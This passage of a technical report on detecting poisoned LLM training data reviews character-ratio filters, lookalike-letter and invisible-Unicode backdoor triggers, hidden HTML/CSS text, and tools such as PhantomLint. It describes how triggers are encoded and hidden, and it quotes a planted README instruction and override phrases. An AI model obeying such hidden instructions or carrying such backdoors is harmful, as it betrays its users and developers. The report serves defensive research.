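| Gopher | hash signs per word; ellipses per word | at most 0.1 each |
| Gopher | words that contain a letter | at least 80% |
| *MAP-Neo* | symbols per word | below 0.5 |
| *MAP-Neo* | words without a letter | at most 40% |
| *FLUX* | non-alphanumeric characters | at most 25% |
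| Data-Juicer | special characters, including spaces and digits | at most 25% by default |
| BLOOM | special characters, including emoji | set for each language |
| Baidu | special characters | set for each language, otherwise 40% |

The developers of these pipelines chose the limits to remove junk, not poison.

### Poison that should raise the shares

Random-token gibberish should raise the non-ASCII share most. The size of the increase depends on the tokenizer, because a vocabulary built for many languages contains more non-Latin tokens than one built for English. Suppose a poisoned document has 500 characters of real prose, 1% of them non-ASCII, followed by 2,500 characters of gibberish, 20% of them non-ASCII (an invented figure). The non-ASCII share of the whole document is then 505/3,000, or 17%, which would be very unusual for an English page.

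Data-Juicer's ratio could miss the same document because it counts spaces along with punctuation and digits. About one in six characters in English prose is a space, so prose with 17% spaces and 3% punctuation and digits scores 20%. Random tokens often join together, so gibberish might have only 8% spaces. If it also had 11% punctuation and digits, it would score 19% and look slightly cleaner than the prose.

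The random Unicode that Zhang, Rando and colleagues used in 2024 should also affect the two shares differently. Most Unicode characters are letters, mainly Chinese ones, so a string drawn evenly from all Unicode characters would be almost entirely non-ASCII but have a fairly low symbol share.

A trigger in brackets contains symbols too, but too few to matter. If a document has N characters and a symbol share of s, inserting m characters with a symbol share of t changes the document's share by

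m(t − s) / (N + m)

The trigger word SUDO in angle brackets has six characters, two of them symbols. Adding it to a 6,000-character article with a symbol share of 3% raises the share to 182 / 6,006, or 3.03%, about the same as adding a pair of parentheses. An attacker would have to insert the trigger 2,640 times to raise the share to 25%.

Hu and colleagues' trigger of ten half-width Japanese full stops would give the same article a non-ASCII share of 0.17% if the rest of the text were ASCII. A clean article of that length with 40 curly quotation marks and dashes has a share of 0.67%, so a detector that ranked documents by this ratio would put the clean article well above the poisoned one.

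### Lookalike letters

The shares are even less useful for detecting letters from another alphabet. A homoglyph is a character that looks the same as another but has a different Unicode number, such as the Latin o and the Cyrillic о. Unicode's list of homoglyphs has 1,861 mappings onto ASCII characters, according to *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026). A Cyrillic о is a letter, so it adds nothing to the symbol share, and twelve of them in an otherwise ASCII page of 6,000 characters make a non-ASCII share of only 0.2%.

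Lookalike characters can work as triggers. For *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) altered a small part of a training set, replacing a short run of characters in each example with lookalikes and changing the label. They then fine-tuned existing models on the altered and clean examples together. With 3% of the data poisoned, the backdoor in a toxic-comment detector worked at least 97% of the time.

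The tokenizer helped the attack by replacing the altered words, which it could not represent, with a placeholder for unknown text. The model learned to treat this placeholder as the trigger. Most recent tokenizers can represent any character as bytes and do not need a placeholder, but the altered words would still become rare sequences of tokens.

*Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) used Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes of the letter o as triggers in an image generator's text encoder. The attacker alters the model itself, so only the trigger is relevant to detecting poisoned documents.

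*No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares how many lookalike characters are available in 24 scripts. Latin, Cyrillic and Greek share many letter shapes, while native Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters have almost no lookalikes. Poison that uses lookalikes is therefore mainly a concern for text in those three alphabets.

### Language and genre

Both ratios mostly measure language and genre, which is their main problem. The harmless Hindi sentence has a non-ASCII share of 83%, compared with 17% for the gibberish example. The harmless line of code has nearly seven times the symbol share of the English sentence. In a corpus that mixes languages and genres, ordinary Hindi pages, source code, tables and lists will score highest.

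Data-Juicer's *"Bad" Data Exhibition* lists documents that its filters caught, including a Wikipedia index of pages about the politics of each year, with a special-character ratio of 0.86, and a book's page list, with the numbers 1 to 742 on separate lines and a ratio of 0.999. A related filter, which looks for a low share of letters and digits, caught a Bulgarian page that uses vertical bars to draw the family tree of the Greek gods. Such pages are false positives when the filters are used to detect poison, though a developer may be right to drop them anyway because a model learns little from them.

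The definition used affects how extreme these pages look. One line of the Wikipedia index lists the years from 1960 to 1969, separated by hyphens. All but one of its 74 characters are digits, spaces or punctuation, so its special-character ratio is 99%. Ten are symbols in the narrower sense, so its symbol share is 14%. The narrower definition would produce fewer false positives on lists of numbers but would not help with source code.

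Poison that imitates its genre is harder to detect by its share of symbols. Malicious code among real code has the usual brackets and operators, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that Poison Fountain's files passed a code pipeline almost as often as genuine ones.

### Scoring within one language or source

The obvious remedy is to compare each document with others of the same kind. Suppose half of a corpus is English and half is Hindi. The English half has a mean non-ASCII share of 1% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the Hindi half has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The whole corpus has a mean of 40.5% and a standard deviation of about 40 points. An English page with a share of 20% is half a standard deviation below the overall mean, so a detector that flags high values would miss it. Among English pages alone, it is 19 standard deviations above the mean.

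Several pipelines already adapt their filters to the data. *CulturaX* (2023) sets the threshold for each measure, including special characters, at a percentile of its distribution within each language. *DCAD-2000* (2025) replaces fixed thresholds with anomaly detection on eight features, one of them the special-character ratio. For existing corpora, Data-Juicer has a separate recipe for each source and derives thresholds from a three-standard-deviation rule. Its recipe for arXiv papers, which combines several filters, keeps 95.99% of the documents.

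The most thorough test of such methods is *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a corpus in more than 1,000 languages. Its developers tried several ways of adapting English thresholds to nine test languages and trained 207 models on the results. For the Gopher quality filters, the best method set each threshold to remove the same fraction of text in the new language as the original removed in English. Models trained on the finished corpus beat those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. This is good evidence that thresholds should depend on language, but the tests measured model quality, not how much poison the filters caught.

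Scoring by language also requires a program to identify the language first, and random tokens don't belong to any language. *FineWeb2* discards pages when the identifier's confidence is below a cutoff, which is set one standard deviation below the median for that language and kept between 0.3 and 0.9. This step may well remove gibberish in many scripts before any symbol rule applies.

The baseline for a small language can be unreliable. *FineWeb2* found that for about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the language's typical words. Many of these documents were in a larger, related language. If the two languages use different letters, a clean page in the smaller one could look like an outlier in its own corpus.

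Some pipelines count characters by script instead of comparing ASCII with everything else. *AuthBench* (2026), a benchmark for identifying authors, computes a script-match ratio, the share of a text's letters that belong to the scripts expected for its language. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024), on training data for Indian languages, removes documents with a large share of characters that are neither Latin nor Indic. Either measure would give the Hindi sentence a normal score and mark the gibberish as odd. But a handful of lookalike letters would barely change either measure, because both are averages over the whole document.

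### Mixed scripts inside a word

Checking each word separately avoids averaging over the whole document. A program looks up the script of every letter and flags any word that mixes two scripts, such as an English word with one Cyrillic о. It flags even a single such word in a document of any length.

Checking for words that mix scripts should also work well on random tokens, since many of them join without a space. If one token in ten were in a non-Latin script, a "word" of four random tokens would mix scripts about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Words in clean English text rarely mix scripts, apart from terms such as "β-carotene".

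Unicode's security standard, UTS #39, specifies a check of this kind to catch fake domain names. Nemecek and colleagues applied it to watermarks that hide a signal in finished text by swapping letters for lookalikes or adding invisible characters. The check removed the swaps between scripts. The stricter of its two settings also removed Latin letters embedded in text in other scripts, a mix that is common in languages such as Japanese.

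The same experiments showed that a mixed-script check misses many letter swaps. When Nemecek and colleagues allowed no swaps between scripts, languages in Latin script kept 93 to 95% of their capacity to carry hidden bits through letter swaps. Most of that capacity comes from variants such as full-width and mathematical letters, which the check doesn't flag. An attacker could use these variants as triggers, although many look noticeably different from normal letters.

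Nemecek and colleagues removed the watermark in all 40 language varieties by combining Unicode's mapping for lookalikes with its conversion of variants and unusual spaces to their plain forms. A developer could run the same conversion on training text and inspect the words that change. Some changes would not indicate poisoning, since the conversion also turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2.

The conversion table has to be complete, because a single letter it misses could be the trigger. *Attacking Only Half the Data* used a hand-made table of 47 mappings to undo lookalike swaps in another set of texts. The table restored only 31% of the documents exactly, because it lacked a Cyrillic version of the capital I. The other documents were still readable.

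These tests measure how well a program removes lookalikes but don't measure false positives, which scanned documents are likely to cause. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) studied documents in Uzbek, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. It classified 359 lookalike errors by hand and found that errors were almost five times as dense on pages with both alphabets as on pages with one. None of these errors were malicious, but a detector tuned on English web pages would flag many such documents.

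In 32 of the 359 cases, or 8.9%, the whole word had switched to the other alphabet. A check for mixed alphabets within a word would miss these, and an attacker could make the same switch on purpose, for example by writing the English word "cope" entirely in Cyrillic letters. To find it, a program would have to compare the word's script with that of its neighbors, then test whether the lookalike mapping turns it into a common English word. The second step would keep the program from flagging every genuine Russian name in an English article.

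Ordinary spelling checkers are another defense. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these checkers easily find words with swapped letters, so they designed a second attack that uses fluent sentences from a language model as triggers. Counting characters or scripts would not reveal these sentences.

### Chinese spam in model vocabularies

Unwanted text can also consist of characters that are normal for its script. A tokenizer's vocabulary is built from strings that occur often in a sample of text, so a long phrase with its own token was probably common in that sample. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) examined the vocabularies of OpenAI's GPT models and 23 others. In the vocabulary of GPT-4o and several later models, more than 23% of the tokens with over two Chinese characters referred to pornography or online gambling.

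The researchers also used the positions of such tokens in the vocabulary to estimate how common the related pages were. They estimated that pages related to one such token, a person's name, made up around 0.5% of GPT-4o's training data. They checked the method on C4 and the Pile, whose contents are public, but the figure for GPT-4o remains an inference.

A Unicode ratio could not have separated these pages from the rest of the Chinese web, because a casino advertisement and a newspaper article both consist almost entirely of Chinese characters. Both have a non-ASCII share near 100% and would pass a script-match test. Scoring within Chinese text would help only if the spam had unusual punctuation or digits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues labeled the tokens with a fine-tuned language model, based on each token's meaning and its search engine results.

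The study calls this material pollution and does not show that anyone planted the pages to change a model's behavior, so the material is not evidence of data poisoning. Spammers have an obvious commercial reason to fill the web with such phrases, whether or not anyone trains a model on them.

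## Invisible Unicode characters

Invisible characters hide text from people, but a scanner can search for their code points as easily as for the letter e. Deciding which ones are suspicious is harder, because several writing systems and many ordinary emoji depend on invisible characters.

### Five families

Unicode numbers its characters in hexadecimal (base 16), so U+200B is character number 8,203. A scanner should look for at least these five families:

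| Family | Code points | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | U+200B to U+200D, U+2060, U+FEFF | controlling line breaks and the joining of letters |
| Tags | U+E0000 to U+E007F | labeling the language of a text |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00 to U+FE0F, U+E0100 to U+E01EF | choosing a variant of the preceding character |
| Bidirectional controls | U+061C, U+200E, U+200F, U+202A to U+202E, U+2066 to U+2069 | ordering text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts |
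| Control codes | U+0000 to U+001F, U+007F to U+009F | controlling printers and terminals |

The zero-width space (U+200B) marks a place where a line may break, which is useful in languages such as Khmer that don't put spaces between words. The word joiner (U+2060) prevents a line break. The zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) separates two letters that would otherwise connect, and the zero-width joiner (U+200D) connects characters. U+FEFF at the start of a file is the byte-order mark, which programs use to determine how the file stores its characters.

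The Unicode tag block contains an invisible copy of each printable ASCII character. The letter A is U+0041 and its tag is U+E0041, so adding 0xE0000 to the code point of every character in an English sentence makes the sentence invisible. Security researchers call this ASCII smuggling. The block is now largely deprecated, according to Microsoft (2026).

*Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) explains that Unicode has 256 variation selectors, which display nothing after an ordinary letter. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte, and a run of them can encode any data.

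The last two families can make the displayed text differ from the stored text. For example, *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes attacks on source code that use the right-to-left override (U+202E) to change the displayed order of characters and the backspace (U+0008) to hide characters.

These five families leave out some invisible characters, such as the soft hyphen (U+00AD), which marks where a word may be split and appears only if the line breaks there. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, checked all 235 code points that Unicode classes as "control" or "format" and found 130 that displayed nothing. A scanner built on those two classes would miss the variation selectors, which Unicode classes as marks. Unicode's list of "default-ignorable" characters is a better starting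 point, since it covers the soft hyphen and every family in the table except control codes.

### From web page to token

An invisible character can influence a model only if it survives every step between the web page and the training run. Li, Eichler and colleagues tracked their 130 characters through most of these steps.

Researchers put 130 invisible characters into text on Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit and LinkedIn, and recovered all of them from each site. In the page source, which is what a crawler saves, Reddit had escaped all 130 and LinkedIn had escaped 105, which means they were written as codes, such as `&#8203;` for the zero-width space. A scanner that runs on raw pages must therefore decode these codes first. PDFs preserved only 20 of the 130 characters with one font and 2 with another.

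The researchers also rebuilt the cleaning steps of six corpora, including C4, Dolma and FineWeb, and ran sentences with invisible characters through them. Only the Pile's steps deleted any of the characters, namely U+FEFF and six obsolete formatting codes (U+206A to U+206F). Some pipelines gave the altered sentences lower quality scores, so a filter might drop a whole document even though no step deletes the characters.

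This test used sentences as inputs, not web pages, so it didn't cover the extraction of text from HTML. Extractors probably keep most invisible characters, since extraction doesn't obviously require changing the text inside a paragraph. BLOOM's pipeline is stricter than these six pipelines because it removes non-printing characters.

Unicode normalization, which converts different encodings of the same text to a standard form, doesn't remove zero-width characters. NFC merges a letter and a separate accent into one character, and NFKC also converts variant characters to their plain forms. Nemecek and colleagues report that NFC removes almost nothing from their watermarks and that NFKC removes only the variants. Some programs remove zero-width characters when text is copied and pasted, and the full version of Unicode's mapping for lookalike letters also removes them. A developer who wants a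 corpus without them has to add a step that deletes them.

The last step is the tokenizer. Li, Eichler and colleagues inserted each of the 130 characters after the letter A and counted the extra tokens. Four of the ten tokenizers they tested gave these results:

| Tokenizer | 1 extra token | 2 extra | 3 extra | 4 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 20 | 106 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 13 | 42 | 64 |
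| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 20 | 9 | 96 |
| Mistral 7B | 11 | 1 | 13 | 105 |

None of these four tokenizers ignored any of the characters. They encode only a few as single tokens and split the rest into bytes or short groups of bytes. Most of the characters that take four tokens are probably tag characters, which are four bytes long in UTF-8. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* likewise reports that several tokenizers use four tokens for more than 90% of variation selectors.

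The tokenizer of T5-small, an older and smaller model, ignored six of the characters and produced one token for each of the other 124. Each of those tokens is probably the placeholder for unknown text, which would make the 124 characters indistinguishable to the model.

### Invisible triggers

This placeholder made the first invisible triggers work. In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) attacked models that classify reviews as positive or negative. They inserted invisible characters, chosen from 24 zero-width Unicode characters and 31 ASCII control codes, into one word of a review and changed the review's label to the one they wanted the model to give. With the altered word at the end of the review, the backdoor worked on at least 99.3% of test reviews in each of the three datasets. Accuracy on clean reviews hardly fell.

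Changing more characters made the trigger stronger. In one test on film reviews, with 10% of the training data poisoned, changing one character of a word in the middle of the review gave a success rate of 71.8%, and changing three raised it to 99.6%.

As in the lookalike-letter attack, the placeholder that replaced the altered word became the real trigger. All 24 zero-width characters therefore had the same effect, and an ordinary word missing from the vocabulary might have set off the backdoor by accident.

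With current tokenizers, an attacker can instead choose a specific sequence of invisible characters that almost never occurs by chance, and several attackers could use different sequences without interfering. A developer can no longer look for an excess of unknown words, but searching for the invisible characters' code points works as well as it did in 2020.

The best evidence that newer models learn such sequences comes from a benign use. Li, Eichler and colleagues wanted to let writers prove that someone had fine-tuned a model on their texts. They inserted a cue and a reply, both made of invisible characters, into each text and fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on 1,000 documents. They then gave each model a passage containing the cue and checked whether its output contained the reply's 12 characters in the right order.

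When 40 of the 1,000 documents contained the series, the models produced the reply for 28% to 88% of the prompts, depending on the model and the type of text. In more than 100,000 attempts, they never produced the reply of a series that was absent from their training data. The cue works much like a trigger, although the reply is harmless. The experiments used adapters and three passes over a small dataset, so they don't show that a model would learn such a sequence from a few hundred documents during pretraining.

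These texts would be very easy to detect. In early trials, single invisible characters had a weak effect, so the researchers inserted groups of four about every eight words. At that rate, a 360-word blog post contains about 180 invisible characters. A backdoor trigger could be much shorter, but a scanner could still detect it from a single character that doesn't belong.

An attacker gains little by using invisible characters to hide poison in a pretraining corpus, because hardly anyone reads the documents. Invisible characters are more useful after training, when the attacker has to place the trigger in a web page or email that a person might read. They could also help in fine-tuning data, which people are more likely to inspect by hand.

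### Ordinary uses

The most common benign uses of invisible characters are probably in emoji and in the spelling of certain languages. The "woman technologist" emoji is a woman emoji, a zero-width joiner and a laptop emoji. A red heart is often an older heart symbol followed by a variation selector that specifies the colored version. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales are each a black flag followed by tag characters that spell a region code, such as "gbwls" for Wales.

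Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner inside many common words. The verb *mi-khāham* ("I want"), for example, has one after the prefix *mi* to keep it from connecting to the stem. In many Indian scripts, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner determine whether neighboring consonants merge into a combined shape. The word "Sri" in the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka normally contains a zero-width joiner.

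Arabic and Hebrew pages may contain bidirectional controls to keep numbers, punctuation and Latin names in the right place. Soft hyphens come from publishing software and websites that split long words. Byte-order marks can end up in the middle of a document when a program joins files without removing the mark at the start of each. Microsoft (2021) observed a steady rise in the use of soft hyphens and word joiners in phishing emails, but noted that neither character is malicious in itself.

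The best figure for how common such characters are comes from *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026). Nakibly and Babo searched the README files (introductory pages) of the two million most-starred projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found suspicious patterns of invisible Unicode in 1,777 files, or 0.09%, and decoded all 1,797 passages by hand.

Almost all of the invisible characters came from harmless emoji, flags, Persian or Arabic spellings, font variants or copying and pasting. Most of the rest were in security projects that demonstrated attacks. Only one passage contained an instruction for an AI system reading the file. The instruction, written in Unicode tag characters, was for language models to praise every code change by a named contributor and to keep the instruction secret.

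The 0.09% figure can't be applied directly to a web corpus. Most READMEs are in English, and a corpus with many Persian pages would have a far higher rate. The scanner also counted only certain patterns of invisible characters, such as zero-width characters inside words or in runs.

Unusual spaces, which have a width and look like normal spaces, are much more common than invisible characters. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) reports that in a sample of biomedical papers, 17% contained a thin space and 15% a no-break space. The database PubMed kept more than 95% of both, while OpenAlex kept none, so the same paper can look unusual or ordinary depending on where a developer downloads it.

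Language models also produce such spaces. Nemecek and colleagues recount that in April 2025 the education company Rumi reported narrow no-break spaces (U+202F) in long answers from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI called them a side effect of training, though many people had taken them for a hidden watermark. A scanner that treated these spaces as suspicious would flag a lot of harmless machine-written text.

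### Counting by family and run length

The simplest feature is the share of a document's characters that are invisible. Like the symbol share, it depends on the unit. Suppose a document has 1,000 visible ASCII characters and someone adds 40 tags, enough for a short sentence:

- By character, the invisible share is 40 / 1,040 = 3.8%.
- By UTF-8 byte, it is 160 / 1,160 = 13.8%, because each tag takes four bytes.
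- By token, it is between 32% and 39%, if the visible text takes about 250 tokens and each tag takes three or four.

Whatever the unit, a single ratio can't distinguish a hidden message from correct spelling. Each of these four invented documents has 1,000 visible characters and 40 invisible ones:

| Document | Invisible characters | Share of characters | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian article | 40 zero-width non-joiners | 3.8% | 1 |
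| English page with a 40-letter hidden message | 40 tags | 3.8% | 40 |
| English page with a 5-letter hidden message | 40 zero-width spaces and non-joiners | 3.8% | 40 |
| English advertisement with 40 split words | 40 tags | 3.8% | 1 |

The third document uses a binary code that represents each letter with eight zero-width characters, using one character for 0 and another for 1. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) describes a similar code that also uses a third character to separate words or letters.

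The longest run separates the two hidden messages from the Persian article. It doesn't separate the advertisement from the article, but the character family does, since tag characters have no use in the middle of an English word. A scanner can therefore distinguish all four cases by recording a count and a longest run for each family, which takes almost no extra computation.

Runs of invisible characters in benign text are usually short. Some emoji contain a variation selector followed directly by a joiner, a run of two. The Welsh flag has six tags in a row, five for the letters and one to mark the end. A rule that reports every run of three or more would catch it, so the rule needs an exception for the exact sequences of the English, Scottish and Welsh flags. An exception for any tags that follow a black flag would be too broad, because an attacker could hide a whole message in those tags.

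Neighboring characters help in judging short runs of invisible characters. A zero-width non-joiner is normal between two Persian letters but odd between two English ones. The check is imperfect even in Persian, because some letters never connect to the next one. A non-joiner after such a letter has no visible effect, so an attacker could use it as a trigger, but careless typing could also put one there.

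### Hidden instructions and phishing

Two reports from 2026 are often relevant to discussions of invisible text, although neither tested training data. The first, *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026), measured whether finished models follow invisible instructions. Graves hid an instruction in each of 30 trivia questions telling the model to reply with a particular wrong answer. He wrote the instruction either in tags, which use one invisible character per character of text, or in the binary code, which uses eight. "Reply VIOLET" took 12 tags or 96 zero-width characters.

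Graves tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all older than the current ones, and graded 8,308 answers. The models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time when they had no tools and no hint that the question contained hidden text. With a tool for running Python code but no hint, they followed it 0% to 11% of the time. The rates became high only when the models had both the tool and a hint about the encoding, reaching 98% to 100% in the most susceptible cases.

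The best encoding depended on the model. With the tool and hints, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction encoded in tags, while GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of those encoded in binary and almost none of those in tags.

Invisible text could still be harmful in training data, despite the low rates without hints. Graves's models had to work out an unfamiliar code within one conversation, whereas training adjusts a model to the sequences in its data. The fine-tuned models of Li, Eichler and colleagues reproduced invisible sequences without any explanation. But learning to repeat a sequence doesn't require understanding the text it encodes, so invisible characters are probably better suited to triggers than to payloads.

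The second report concerns phishing. Microsoft had written a rule that searched emails for tags to find hidden instructions to AI assistants. On February 8, 2026, the rule matched roughly 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and the daily count later peaked at 2.37 million. The messages advertised business loans and contained no hidden instructions. The senders had put a single invisible tag inside words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognize those words. Heavy use of this trick lasted about three months.

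A similar trick could help poisoned text pass a corpus filter that relies on word lists. It also changes the tokens the model trains on, since the tokenizer may split "funding" into "fun", a few tokens for the tag character, and "ding".

Microsoft's numbers also show how much precision depends on the amount of abuse. The first version of the rule kept matching the English, Scottish and Welsh flag emoji. After Microsoft excluded them, precision was still very low because most of the remaining matches were harmless, such as messages from email-security systems and from researchers testing the technique. Once the campaign began, its domains accounted for about 96% of the matches, even though the rule had hardly changed.

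More than 99% of the phishing messages also triggered defenses that didn't depend on the tags, such as sender reputation checks. Training documents often lack comparable information, so detecting poisoned ones depends more on the characters themselves.

### Flagging or stripping

A developer who finds invisible characters in a document can flag it for removal or review, or strip the characters and keep the rest. Flagging every document that contains them is impractical in a large corpus. Even at the GitHub rate of 0.09%, a billion pages would produce 900,000 flags, and a rule that flagged every joiner would remove much of the Persian text.

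Stripping keeps these pages but can damage them:

| Characters stripped | What breaks |
|---|---|
| Zero-width non-joiners | spelling in Persian and some Indian languages |
| Zero-width joiners | combined emoji, and combined letters in scripts such as Sinhala |
| Zero-width spaces | marked word boundaries in languages such as Khmer |
| Variation selectors | the style of some emoji, and rare forms of Chinese characters |
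| Tags | the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which turn into black flags |
| Bidirectional controls | the displayed order of some mixed text |
| All control codes | line breaks and tabs, and so the structure of much source code |
| Soft hyphens and byte-order marks | almost nothing |

The damage to spelling is probably the most serious for a language model, because the model would learn to write these languages incorrectly. For this reason, Graves warns against removing all zero-width characters and recommends targeting the patterns that encodings use. A developer could delete tag characters outside the three flags, long runs of characters from any family, and joiners between letters that don't need them. Soft hyphens and byte-order marks can be deleted wherever they appear.

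Microsoft advises removing invisible characters before matching keywords, and the same applies to a corpus filter that looks for particular words. However, the pipeline should count the characters before removing them, because removal also destroys the evidence that someone tampered with a document. A developer could use the counts to find other documents from the same source.

Stripping an invisible trigger also leaves the payload in place. This may not matter much in a pretraining corpus, where a few hundred pages of gibberish without a trigger are unlikely to do noticeable harm. Fine-tuning data is more sensitive. An attacker might add examples in which an assistant obeys harmful requests whenever an invisible trigger is present. If the developer strips the trigger but keeps the examples, they teach the model to obey harmful requests in general. Ordinary testing would be more likely to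 reveal this behavior than to reveal a backdoor, but dropping the flagged examples avoids the problem, and a fine-tuning set is usually small enough for someone to review the flagged ones.

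## Text hidden by page markup and styling

Text made of ordinary letters can also be hidden. A web page's source determines which words the browser displays, where, and in what color, so anyone who controls the source can include a paragraph that no visitor sees. A scan for invisible characters misses this paragraph, so a detector has to measure how much text is in the source but not on the screen.

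Most research on hidden text concerns prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a page or file for an AI model to read later. These studies show how common hidden text is and how well programs can find it, but nobody seems to have measured how often it poisons training data.

### Ways to hide text

The simplest way is an HTML comment, which starts with `<!--` and ends with `-->`. Browsers never display comments, and web developers use them for notes. CSS, the language that controls a page's styling, offers many other ways, and most have an equivalent in PDF files. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes these:

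| Method | In a web page | In a PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Switched-off text | `display: none` | a layer set to "off", or a mode that draws letters with no outline or fill |
| Matching colors | white text on a white background | the same |
| Tiny text | font size at or near zero | the same |
| Covered text | an image on top of the text | the same |
| Off-page text | a position 9,999 pixels to the left | coordinates outside the displayed area |
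| Clipping | a visible area of zero size | the same |
| Transparency | `opacity: 0` | a fully transparent color |
| Altered font | a font that draws blank or different letters | the same |
| Hidden text that leaves a gap | `visibility: hidden` | none |

Many of these methods have everyday uses. A closed menu is often a block of text with `display: none`. According to the University of Illinois' *Hiding Content Techniques*, screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, skip such text. Web developers therefore use other CSS techniques to hide text that is meant only for screen readers. Software that makes scanned PDFs searchable adds invisible letters to the image of each page. A rule against invisible PDF letters would flag all these scans, although a person can see every word in the image.

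### Comparing the source with the screen

A more general approach is to compare two versions of the text, regardless of how words were hidden. A program extracts all the words from the file, then renders the page as an image and reads it with optical character recognition (OCR). Words that occur only in the extracted version are probably hidden. If a page has 500 extracted words and OCR finds 470 of them, its hidden share is 30/500, or 6%. A searchable scan would score close to zero, since its invisible words match the visible ones.

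Murray's tool PhantomLint applies this idea to hidden prompts in PDFs and web pages:

1. It splits the document into small blocks of text.
2. It looks in each block for passages similar in meaning to ten stock phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions", and skips blocks without a match.
3. It makes an image of just the area that a matching block occupies.
4. It runs OCR on the image and lists the block's words that the OCR didn't find.
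5. It reports a hidden prompt if the missing words overlap the suspicious passage.

The area has to be small because PhantomLint compares sets of words, so hidden words would not count as missing if the same words were visible elsewhere in the image. OCR can read text that people can't, such as very light gray letters on white, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

In Murray's tests, the tool found the hidden prompt in all 26 files that he made to cover the different methods, and in all 113 real documents that had one, mostly CVs and preprints. It flagged none of the six documents with visible prompts. Among 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, it flagged three, all wrongly. Two of the errors came from OCR failures on non-English letters and one from very small print.

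Three errors in 3,257 papers is a false-positive rate of 0.092%, although with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.27%.

Both results are probably better than the tool would achieve in a search for poison. Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for phrases much like the ones in the tool's list, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence of how well the tool detects text with different wording. The list also keeps false positives down, because the tool checks only the few blocks that match. A developer looking for poison may not know what phrases to expect. Murray did not test the tool without the list. It would then have to check every block, and any closed menu or OCR mistake could raise a false alarm.

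PhantomLint is also slow, averaging 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop. At that rate, a billion such documents would take more than 2,000 years on one machine.

Working out from the markup what a person would see takes less computation than rendering the document. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, does this for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Li examined ten widely used text extractors and found 19 places in these formats where at least one extractor reads text that a person can't see, and 12 where at least one drops visible text. Li's defense, Prism, uses the rules of the file format to determine what is visible, which takes about half a millisecond per document. It renders a document only when the rules are not enough.

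Web pages are harder to handle this way. Their styling is often in a separate file, which a crawl of page sources doesn't include, and their layout can depend on scripts and the size of the window. A program can easily find `display: none` next to a paragraph, but it can't tell whether white text is on a white background if the background color is in a file it doesn't have.

### What text extractors keep

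The comparison has to happen before text extraction. Suppose a page contains these two paragraphs:

`<p>The museum opens at ten.</p>`
`<p style="color:white">Acme makes the best phones.</p>`

An extractor that keeps both visible and hidden text will output "The museum opens at ten. Acme makes the best phones." Nothing in this output shows that the second sentence was white. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild*, every pipeline strips the HTML before it applies any quality filter, so those filters can't use the styling. A developer who has only the finished corpus would need to go back to the stored crawl to check the styling.

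Hidden text can harm a model only if the extractor keeps it. The two extractors that matter most for open corpora are Trafilatura, used for RefinedWeb and FineWeb, and Resiliparse, used for DCLM and Dolma, according to *AICC* (2025). Both work from the page source without rendering it. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) notes that the largest open datasets use rule-based extractors like these, which are easier to run at scale than neural ones. There seems to be no published test of how much hidden text either one keeps, so their documentation is the best guide.

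By default, Resiliparse extracts all the text in the body of a page except scripts, styles and a few other elements that are usually invisible, according to its user guide, *HTML2Text*. Its reference page, also titled *HTML2Text*, adds comments to the list of exclusions. A "main content" setting removes menus, footers and, as far as possible without rendering the page, invisible elements. NVIDIA's data-cleaning toolkit turns this setting on by default (*stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse*). The toolkit also leaves out the text descriptions of images, another place where an attacker could put words that most visitors don't see.

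This table combines the documentation with what should follow from how each method works:

| Hidden text | Resiliparse, default | Resiliparse, main content | Text from a browser | Browser image plus OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comments | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| `display: none` on the element itself | probably kept | probably dropped | dropped | dropped |
| `display: none` in a separate style file | kept | probably kept | dropped | dropped |
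| White or tiny text | kept | probably kept | kept | mostly dropped |
| Off-page text | kept | probably kept | kept | dropped |

Guessing visibility from markup can also remove visible text. On the user guide's example page, the main-content setting drops a link with the `aria-hidden` attribute, which hides an element from screen readers but leaves it on the screen.

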